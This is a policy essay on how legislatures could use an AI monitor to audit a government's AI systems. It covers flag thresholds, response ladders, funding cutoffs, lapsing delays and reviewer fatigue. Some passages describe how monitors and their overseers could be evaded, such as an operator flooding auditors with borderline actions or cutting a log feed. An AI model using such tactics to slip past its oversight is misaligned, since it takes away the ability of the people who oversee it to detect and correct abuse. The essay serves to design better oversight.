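A separate branch of government could avoid some of these problems. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons draws on the Chinese revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen, who proposed a "control" power that would audit, censure and impeach officials. Sun thought a legislature would overuse those powers if its majority opposed the president, and might otherwise never use them. Taiwan adopted the idea as the Control Yuan, which can also demand corrective measures. For AI, Bogiatzis-Gibbons imagines a body that could stop a system or restrict its deployment.

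Sun wanted voters to elect this branch, but Taiwan did not keep that feature. If a president nominates the members and the president's party confirms them, the branch may be separate in name only. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that most countries will not rewrite their constitutions for this purpose, and suggests an agency with a board that the legislature appoints and can remove only for good cause. That could work in some parliamentary systems. In the United States, such an agency would conflict with the Supreme Court's rulings on executive power if it could do more than report.

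For the United States, a legislative audit office looks like the best choice to run the monitor. Its main weakness is that the majority party in Congress may not want problems made public when it also holds the presidency.

### Approval before deployment

Congress could solve much of the access problem by making access a condition of deployment. O'Keefe proposes that Congress forbid advanced AI by default in "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. To use a system in one of these cases, the president would send Congress its technical description, test results, safeguards, authorised users and permitted purposes. Congress would then negotiate changes and vote on an ordinary bill to allow that deployment.

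Congress could approve some things in advance, such as testing and narrow AI systems. It could set each approval to expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the agency broke any condition. O'Keefe mentions automated reporting as one possible condition. If Congress also required a live log feed to the monitor, an agency that cut the feed would lose its legal authority to run the system.

At present the executive can deploy a system while Congress is deadlocked, but under the proposal it would have to wait. Federal employees who willfully violated the ban, and vendors who helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Federal prosecutors answer to the president, so the threat of prosecution might become real only under a later administration. Companies that expect to outlast the current president's administration would have more reason to worry. Congress would also have to enact the ban,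 overriding a veto if the president objected.

O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that a polarised and unpopular Congress is a poor judge of technology and might cripple useful government work. O'Keefe replies that there is no good alternative, and that early Congresses set troop numbers and even daily rations. This precedent shows that detailed control is possible, but an AI system that changes every few months is harder to assess than troop numbers or rations.

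The congressional AI office that O'Keefe proposes would also be well suited to receiving flags, because it would have separate majority and minority staffs, its own experts with security clearances, and its own secure computers. If one party holds the presidency and both houses, the majority staff may suppress the flag about the forty charities, but the minority staff would receive the same flag and have good reason to investigate it.

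The minority could not compel the deputy minister to testify, and secrecy laws might stop it from publishing a classified flag. The majority could also repeal the minority's protected funding, but that would be a public act and easier to notice than an unread report.

### Whether legislators want to know

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained why legislators rarely go looking for abuse. They compared two kinds of oversight. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and steps in when they do.

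McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols take up time on violations that harm none of a legislator's supporters, and because they examine only a sample, they miss many that do. A legislator who responds to an alarm earns a constituent's gratitude, and other people do most of the work of finding the problem.

An AI monitor is a form of police-patrol oversight that reads everything instead of a sample, and it costs less. It can also find abuse that the victims never learn of and so cannot report. Mackler describes a tool that marks asylum applications for extra scrutiny. Applicants are not told, and officers need special authorisation to raise the tool's findings in an interview.

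Making routine oversight cheaper does not change who gets political credit for it. When the president's party holds the majority, its legislators gain little from learning that the tax agency has targeted the other party's donors. A flag from the monitor may even hurt them, because it leaves a dated record and they cannot later claim they did not know. They therefore have reason to want a high threshold for flags, or no monitor at all, while the minority will want more flags than auditors can check.

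The body that holds the monitor could use its routine checks to prompt complaints from those affected. Once an auditor had confirmed a flag, the body could notify the charities concerned, which would then complain to their representatives. It would have to delay the notice during a real fraud investigation, and officials would be tempted to claim that an investigation was always under way.

### Dangers from the holder

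A monitor gives its holder power over officials. In the running example, the monitor raises about 10,000 false flags a day, or more than 14 million in a four-year presidential term. A partisan holder could search them for the most embarrassing and leak a few before an election, without altering the monitor.

Sun worries about both this risk and the risk of silence. Giving both parties' staff the same flags at the same time reduces both, provided that nobody may publish an official's name until a human auditor has confirmed the flag. When Congress and the president come from different parties, the minority in Congress is the president's party, which wants to show that weak flags are weak. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, the minority wants to publicize flags that have been ignored.

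The body holding the monitor could publish error rates, which would help outsiders judge it. It could report how many staged abuses the monitor caught and how many reviewed flags auditors confirmed, with separate figures for each party's officials. If auditors confirmed 30 of 1,000 flags against one party's officials but only 3 of 1,000 against the other's, the monitor would probably be flagging the second group on weaker evidence. The gap could also arise because the two groups do different work or because the auditors are biased, so reviewers who cannot see the officials' party should check a sample of cases.

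The holder could also end up spying on officials. A governing AI's log would include the drafts, questions and half-formed ideas of everyone who used it. Some officials would stop asking for frank legal advice, and others would move sensitive conversations to their phones, where the monitor could not read them. The log might also reveal who had looked up a document before it reached a journalist, which could help the holder identify whistleblowers.

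Rules on how the monitor's logs may be used might not last. Mackler notes that surveillance powers adopted after 2001 to fight terrorism later spread to purposes well beyond it. A monitor could replace names with codes until an auditor opened a flag, and a second body could record every search the holder made. The law could also forbid using the logs for ordinary discipline or leak inquiries. None of these measures would protect officials if a legislature later changed the law, which is a reason to delete old entries on a fixed schedule.

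If a congressional body holds the monitor, American constitutional law limits what that body may do with the findings. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by the vote of one house. It must pass a bill and present it to the president. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that the head of GAO cannot exercise executive power because Congress can remove that official.

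Congress could cut off the executive's computing funds, as Fisher proposes, by passing a spending law. A committee vote probably would not be enough, and an AI inspector could not cut off the funds automatically. Requiring reports to Congress has a stronger legal basis, since Congress may gather information it needs to legislate, but a president would probably claim executive privilege over a live record of conversations between the White House and its AI. A law could avoid that dispute by exempting the president's own office, but the worst orders might begin there.

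### Who checks the monitor

An AI that audits another AI must itself be audited. In *AI auditing AI*, Shark calls this the infinite regress problem and considers adding a third layer of AI, but concludes that the final judgment must be human. Shark also warns that officials may trust a system too readily because another AI has certified it.

Human watchdogs also need oversight. A committee of the inspectors general's council (CIGIE) handles complaints against inspectors general. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report*, a press release from its Republican leaders, GAO found that the council's investigations routinely missed a 150-day deadline and that some final reports misstated the investigators' conclusions. American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability*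 (2026) reports that in September 2026 the House committee advanced a bill to abolish the council and give the White House authority to oversee inspectors general. The equivalent change for an AI monitor would give the operator final authority to oversee the monitor.

The regress can end because each layer has less to examine than the one below it, so people can check the upper layers without another AI. In the running example, the monitor reduces 10 million actions to about 10,000 flags, auditors read 200 of those, and the public sees a page of error rates.

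The final checkers do not have to be impartial if they have opposing interests. The executive wants to find false flags, so its lawyers should have a short time to contest each flag before the holder publishes it. The party out of power wants to find missed abuses, so its staff should receive a random sample of the actions the monitor passed. If only one action in a million is abusive, a sample will rarely include an abuse, so the staff should also be able to plant test cases. Both sides would need to work from the same log, and a court could settle disputes over what was missing from it.

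## Who acts on a flag, and how fast

The forty audits remain in place even after a court settles what was missing from the log. The audit office can show that the notices didn't follow the agency's rules, but it can't withdraw them. The seventh premise is that someone with legal power withdraws the notices, or stops the next batch, before the harm is irreversible.

### From a flag to an order

After the holder receives a flag, a person has to check it, the holder demands an explanation, a court or another authority issues an order, and the operator complies. No government has yet piloted such a monitor, so estimates of how long these steps take have to come from older procedures.

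OpenAI's monitor reads sessions from the company's coding agents within 30 minutes of their end. The closest precedent for the human check is the procedure for urgent complaints from intelligence staff. Under the U.S. Code, an inspector general has 14 days to decide whether such a complaint appears credible. A subpoena adds at least another week, judging by a September 2019 PBS News report that the acting director of national intelligence, already under subpoena from a House committee, was due to testify the following Thursday.

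Courts can move faster. According to Lawfare, the American Civil Liberties Union sued at around 1 a.m. on March 15, 2025 on behalf of five Venezuelan men whom the government was about to deport, and Judge James Boasberg had the case by about 8 a.m. He issued a written order at about 7:26 that evening, shortly after an oral one (Just Security, 2025).

The last column below assumes that the tax agency's system goes on sending forty notices every eleven minutes.

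| Stage | Nearest existing practice | Time | Notices sent meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | A company monitors its own coding agents | Up to 30 minutes | 110 |
| Human check | An inspector general assesses an urgent complaint | Up to 14 days | 73,000 |
| Explanation | A House committee subpoenas an official | At least 7 days | 37,000 |
| Order | A federal judge issues an emergency order | About 18 hours | 4,000 |
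| Compliance | The government obeys the order, or doesn't | Unknown | No limit |

The first four stages take about three weeks, in which the system could send 114,000 notices, more than there are charities to receive them. If an auditor checked the flag in an afternoon and a lawyer went straight to court, the court order could arrive in about a day, after some 5,000 notices. Neither route would have stopped the original forty notices. A late order is still useful because a court can cancel an audit afterwards, but it would be less useful after a deportation or a shooting.

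Compliance is the hardest stage to quantify. OPB's *Trump officials and judge face off over flights to El Salvador* (2025) reports that two planes carrying Venezuelan migrants were in the air when Boasberg ordered the government to turn them around, and that they landed in El Salvador hours later. In the *JGG Contempt Opinion* (2025), Boasberg wrote that the government had transferred the passengers to a Salvadoran prison hours after the order, and found probable cause for criminal contempt. The administration denies any violation. In November 2025, eight months after the flights, Boasberg was restarting the inquiry into who had decided what.

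Sometimes nobody outside an agency knows that it has disobeyed a court order. On March 20, 2025, a federal court issued a restraining order over the use of Social Security data by staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Mealey's *SSA To Court* (2026) reports that the Social Security Administration told the Justice Department only in December that the team might have breached it. A monitor could shorten this stage more than any other, because it can compare each day's log with the terms of the order. But it would need a log that covers outside servers, where team members had shared data, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026).

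O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make executive AI comply with court orders automatically. In the charity case, the system would stop sending notices as soon as the judge signed the order, whatever the deputy minister wanted. Someone would still have to confirm that the order was genuine and decide which pending actions it covered. If the operator wrote the software that did this, it would influence both decisions.

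### The complaint that took 44 days

A flag can stall before it reaches the people who could act on it, even after a watchdog has confirmed it. On August 12, 2019, the office of Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies, received a complaint that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election rival. According to a letter to the House intelligence committee (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019), Atkinson used the full 14 days he was allowed, judged the complaint a credible "urgent concern", and on August 26 sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. The law gave Maguire seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, but he didn't, and the deadline passed on September 2, according to a timeline by Good Morning America.

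The reason was a disagreement about what counts as an "urgent concern". On September 3 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2019) concluded, in *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, that the duty covers only misconduct connected with intelligence activities under the director's authority. The complaint fell outside that definition because it concerned a diplomatic call by the president, who is not a member of the intelligence community. The matter therefore went to the department's Criminal Division instead of to Congress. This is a respectable reading of the words, and the opinion noted that the complainant's knowledge was second-hand. Atkinson countered that earlier directors had passed complaints on even when the inspector general found them not urgent. A law review article, *Interfering with the Watchman* (2020), argues that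 the opinion undermined the disclosure process Congress had created.

Atkinson could not ask a court to decide, because the statute bars judicial review of these steps. He could only tell the committees that a complaint existed, which he did on September 9, and report on September 17 that he and Maguire were at an "impasse". Causes' *DOJ Explains Why it Withheld the Whistleblower Complaint Congress Just Received* describes how Congress received the complaint itself on September 25, as the Justice Department published its opinion. The House impeached Trump that December and the Senate acquitted him. In 2026 the director's office (ODNI) published *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, which accuses Atkinson of relying on second-hand evidence and biased witnesses.

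In March 2022 Congress closed this gap by giving inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what is urgent. In the next delay, which was longer, a May 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, did not reach congressional leaders until February 2, 2026, according to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Much of the text was redacted. When members asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, Gabbard's office cited executive privilege.

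The complainant's lawyer blames Gabbard for the delay, which her office denies (Klepper, 2026, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*). Straight Arrow News' *Secret complaint and disputed timeline drive concerns about DNI Tulsi Gabbard* raises the possibility that the inspector general's own office failed for six months to pass on a request for guidance. The current inspector general, Fox, has written that he would probably not have found the complaint urgent, according to The Republic. The 2022 amendment moved that decision from the director to an official whom the president can choose and, as happened in 2025, dismiss.

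A statute for an AI monitor could avoid both delays by requiring that each confirmed flag go to the committee and the operator at the same time. Maguire could hold up the complaint only because it had to pass through his office. The privilege claim is harder to avoid, because it could still block access to the log entries behind a flag, and recipients can do little with a flag without them.

### Findings without a lawsuit

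GAO can deliver its findings to Congress without anyone's permission, but its difficulty comes afterwards. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel spending may hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request, and must release it unless Congress agrees. According to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, the office must tell Congress when a president withholds money without reporting it, and may sue to have the money released.

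By August 2025 GAO had opened 46 investigations, according to Sen. Patty Murray's office, and had found unlawful withholding of funds for electric vehicle chargers, museums and libraries, and the Head Start programme for young children. In ten recent decisions on its website, GAO found a violation in four, no violation in four, and a mix in two. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, calls the office "hyper partisan" and says its legal views depend on which party holds the presidency. The mixed results show that GAO doesn't condemn everything this administration does, though a fair test of Vought's charge would compare its decisions under presidents of both parties.

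Some findings came very late. In *Department of Health and Human Services*, dated October 7, 2026, GAO found that the department had unlawfully withheld health research money for a fiscal year that had ended more than twelve months earlier. In July 2025, two lawmakers asked GAO whether the Energy Department could divert money from wind and solar research. GAO's answer, that it could not, came in about June 2026, according to the lawmakers' statement in EIN Presswire's *GAO Investigation Requested by Murray, Kaptur Confirms Energy Department Illegally Steered Funding*.

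But GAO's speed alone did not help. On September 25, 2026, Trump proposed to cancel $810 million that would expire five days later, with the House away until after the elections. GAO replied within four days. Its *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) told Congress that a president may not hold money until it expires. White House officials have said they do not feel bound by GAO, and Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) judged that the opinion was unlikely to have any practical effect unless GAO went to court. Trump had done the same with $4.9 billion of foreign aid a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. The Supreme Court let that cancellation stand without finally deciding whether it was lawful.

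GAO told MeriTalk in mid-2025 that a lawsuit was a "last resort". Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump’s nominee for comptroller general?*, relaying Politico, reports that GAO still had not sued by November 2026, although the Supreme Court had indicated that nobody else could sue under the Act. One reason to hesitate is that a loss could establish that even GAO has no standing. Another is that Congress and the executive have historically settled most spending disputes politically, as Brookings notes. Waiting is also risky, because the decision may soon fall to Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy, whom Trump has nominated to lead GAO for 15 years. Ueland told senators he would not be a White House "lackey", according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*. A Senate committee advanced his nomination 8 to 7 on December 1, 2026, according to FedScoop's *Senate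 panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*.

This case is the more worrying of the two for whoever holds a monitor. A better detector would have found the withheld money sooner, but the finding that took four days was no more binding on the White House than the one that took a year.

### A ladder of responses

Most flags will be false, so the holder needs some responses that do little harm in those cases. The table assumes that American law applies and that the holder is a legislative audit office.

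| Response | Who may order it | Harm if the flag is false | Harm if it comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the operator and both parties' staff | The holder | An official is under suspicion for some days | Records disappear, and victims lose time to sue |
| Mandatory explanation | A committee, by subpoena | Staff lose hours, and confidential advice may leak | Officials have time to agree on a story |
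| Delay of one action | A court, or a statute that sets a waiting period in advance | One permit, payment or audit is late | The action may be impossible to undo |
| Suspension of one function | A court, the president, or Congress by statute | Everyone who relies on that function waits | The abuse is repeated thousands of times |
| Shutdown | The president, or Congress by statute | Benefits and defence may stop | The operator may by then be able to ignore the order |

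How sure the holder should be before acting depends on the harm of acting on a false flag, C, and the harm of ignoring a true one, L. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of abuse is above C / (C + L). Suppose a three-day delay to an audit notice does 1 unit of harm and a political audit just before an election does 50. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%. In the running example, 3% of the 200 most severe flags are true, which is enough to justify a delay, but fewer than 0.1% are true in the unsorted pile of 10,000, which is too few. If suspending all tax audits does 1,000 units of harm, the holder would have to be 95% sure, and no flag from the monitor alone could justify it.

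These costs are invented, and the parties would disagree about the real ones. The calculation also treats flags as unrelated, but forty flags about the same office are a reason to skip a rung, since acting on them would prevent much more harm than one audit would cause.

### Suspending the money for computing

Fisher's proposal that Congress cut off funds for the executive's computing belongs near the top of the ladder. In *Rapid fire governance*, Fisher wants the cut to be quick, because AI works so fast that a month's delay might allow the equivalent of years of subversion. Fisher doesn't set out the legal mechanism, and finding one isn't easy.

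Congress can pass a law to cut off the AI's funding, but the president can veto it, and an override needs two-thirds of both houses. Congress could avoid the veto by funding the AI for only 30 days at a time, with each renewal requiring both houses, but either house could then shut down the government's computers in any budget dispute. Congress could instead attach a narrower condition to the funding, such as barring agencies from paying for a system whose log feed to the monitor has been cut. A court can check whether a feed is running much more easily than it can check for "unconstitutional behaviour".

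The executive would still make the payments. A president would be spending money against Congress's wishes, instead of withholding it as in the impoundment disputes, but GAO would again be writing opinions that the White House might ignore. The supplier might be more careful, since it might not be paid. But a company that depends on the same president for contracts and export licences might extend credit.

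An operator that owns its hardware could ignore a suspension for longer, because it has already paid for the chips and needs only electricity and a few staff to keep them running. A law could make it illegal to pay the electricity bill, but that alone wouldn't shut the system down. The armed forces are the most likely to own their machines, so the remedy would be weakest in Fisher's own worst case. Designers could in principle build a system that stops unless the holder sends it a new digital key every week. That might be acceptable for a benefits office, but in an army it would let one congressional office, or whoever stole its keys, disable the country's defences.

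Suspending payment can also stop other services, depending on how the government buys its computing. If one contract covers audits, tax refunds and pensions, all of them stop. A legislature that would have to stop pensions to stop forty audits will probably do neither, and the operator will know it. Separate accounts for each function would help, as would keeping enough trained staff, or an older system, to run the essential ones. Keeping those staff would give up some of the money that automation saves.

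### Whether the monitor should act by itself

Some of the delay would disappear if the monitor could block actions without waiting for anyone. The argument for this is that a governing AI may finish an action before a court can stop it.

The objection to a machine veto is that it transfers power from the operator to whoever holds the monitor. In the running example, a monitor that blocked everything it flagged would stop about 10,000 acceptable actions a day. The holder could also lower the threshold to stop almost any programme it disliked, and describe the change as a technical adjustment. An elected government would in effect need its auditor's permission to govern. The Supreme Court's ruling that the head of GAO cannot exercise executive power suggests that a congressional body could not lawfully hold such a veto.

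As a compromise, a flag could delay an action briefly. The action would then go ahead unless a person had confirmed the flag. This requires the monitor to see each action before it happens. A monitor that reads the log in the afternoon, as in the charity case, would be too late to delay anything. The delay must also be long enough for people to act. Two days would leave time for an auditor's check and for a court order like the one in the deportation case, but an hour would not.

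The volume of flags is a bigger difficulty. If every flag triggered a delay and auditors read 200 a day, about 9,800 delays would expire each day before anyone had reviewed the flagged action. A better rule would delay only the actions with the 200 most severe flags, plus anything on the forbidden-acts list. Auditors would then see six of the nine true flags in time. An operator could still try to overwhelm them by submitting hundreds of borderline actions on the same morning as the one it wanted to get through.

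A temporary delay can block an action entirely if it is imposed late enough. Under America's Impoundment Control Act, a president can withhold money for 45 days, after which it is supposed to be released unless Congress confirms the cut. Trump requested a cut five days before the money expired, so the money expired before the hold did. A partisan with the power to delay actions flagged by a monitor could do the same. For example, a two-day delay in moving a flooded polling station, imposed on the eve of an election, would prevent the move until after the vote. A statute would therefore have to end each delay while the action could still take effect, or send urgent cases to a judge on call. It should also allow only one delay per action, so that the delay can't be renewed indefinitely.

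With those limits, lapsing delays look better than either extreme for actions that are serious, hard to reverse and not urgent. Political audits fit that description well, but police operations and emergency payments mostly don't, so the holder would have to rely on review afterwards for those.

### Reviewers who stop reading

Every version of this depends on the person who confirms the flag. AI auditors do not get tired, as Shark points out, but the people who read their flags do. Ten people sharing 200 flags over an eight-hour day have about 24 minutes for each flag, but only 29 seconds if they share all 10,000.

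A reviewer who dismissed all 200 flags without reading them would be right 97% of the time, so accuracy figures can't be used to identify reviewers who have stopped reading. Automatically confirming every flag is just as easy to hide if nobody rechecks the confirmed cases, and it is more dangerous once a confirmation can halt a government programme.

As far as I know, no one has measured either problem among auditors of a governing AI. The closest evidence is Anthropic's study of its coding agent, in which people who approved actions by hand did no better than an automatic classifier. Professional auditors with 24 minutes per case should do better than those users, but the result is still a reason not to assume that human approval adds anything.

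The holder can test its reviewers with the staged cases it already uses to test the monitor. If it adds five staged abuses a week to each reviewer's flags, then after four weeks a reviewer who catches 90% of abuses will have missed about two of the twenty, and one who dismisses every flag will have missed all of them. Adding false flags with persuasive explanations would identify reviewers who confirm everything. It also helps to have reviewers write down their own view of the log entries before they see the monitor's.

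### When no official acts

If the auditors confirm the flag about the forty charities, but the finance committee's chair ignores it and the minority's staff cannot issue a subpoena, the holder can then publish. Intelligence law offers a cautious model. Someone who has filed an urgent complaint may tell a member of the intelligence committees that it exists and when they filed it, regardless of what has happened to its contents. An audit office could likewise announce the date, agency and general subject of any confirmed flag that had gone unanswered for 30 days. If the law made publication automatic unless a judge extended the deadline, no official could suppress a flag by doing nothing.

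Publicity may have worked in 2019. The House committee's chair released Atkinson's letters on September 19, and the committee received the complaint six days later. But the subpoena and the approaching hearing would also have put pressure on Maguire. In a smaller country, or for a secret programme, naming even the agency and the date might reveal an operation, so a judge would need the power to shorten the announcement as well as postpone it.

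GAO routinely publishes its findings, and the administration has continued to withhold money. Publishing a finding helps only if someone who reads it can act on it. In spending disputes there is often no such reader, because it is unclear who has suffered an injury that a court will recognise. The forty charities would be better placed, since each has received an audit notice and could challenge it in court. But none of them has any way of knowing about the other thirty-nine, the deputy minister's list or the rule that the system ignored, all of which they could learn from a published flag.
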